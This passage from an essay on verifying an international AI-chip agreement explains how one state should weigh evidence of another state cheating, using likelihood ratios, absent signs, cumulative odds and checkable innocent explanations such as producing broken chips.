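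Critics can make a single sign of cheating look much worse than it is by leaving out the signs that did not appear. Suppose each of the five signs appears in half of cheating cases. If inspectors find one and not the other four, the combined likelihood ratio is 5 × 0.56<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.5, which slightly favours honesty.

Explaining away each sign separately is just as misleading. Suppose State B loses some chips in March, releases a surprisingly good model in July and loses more chips, from an unrelated owner, in October. If each event has a ratio of 3 and officials judge each one separately, they start from 3.2 per cent each time, reach 9 per cent three times and never order a special inspection. If the events are independent, the correct figure in October is 47 per cent, which is high enough to suspend some limits.

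State A can guard against both mistakes by keeping a running total of the odds that counts absent signs as well as present ones. It should lean towards responding when the response takes little effort and is easy to reverse, and demand much stronger evidence before it withdraws. It should also turn every innocent explanation into a prediction it can check. If State B says that 3,000 missing chips broke, State B should be able to produce 3,000 broken chips by an agreed date. If State B does, State A can remove the sign from its total. If not, the missing chips should count for more.
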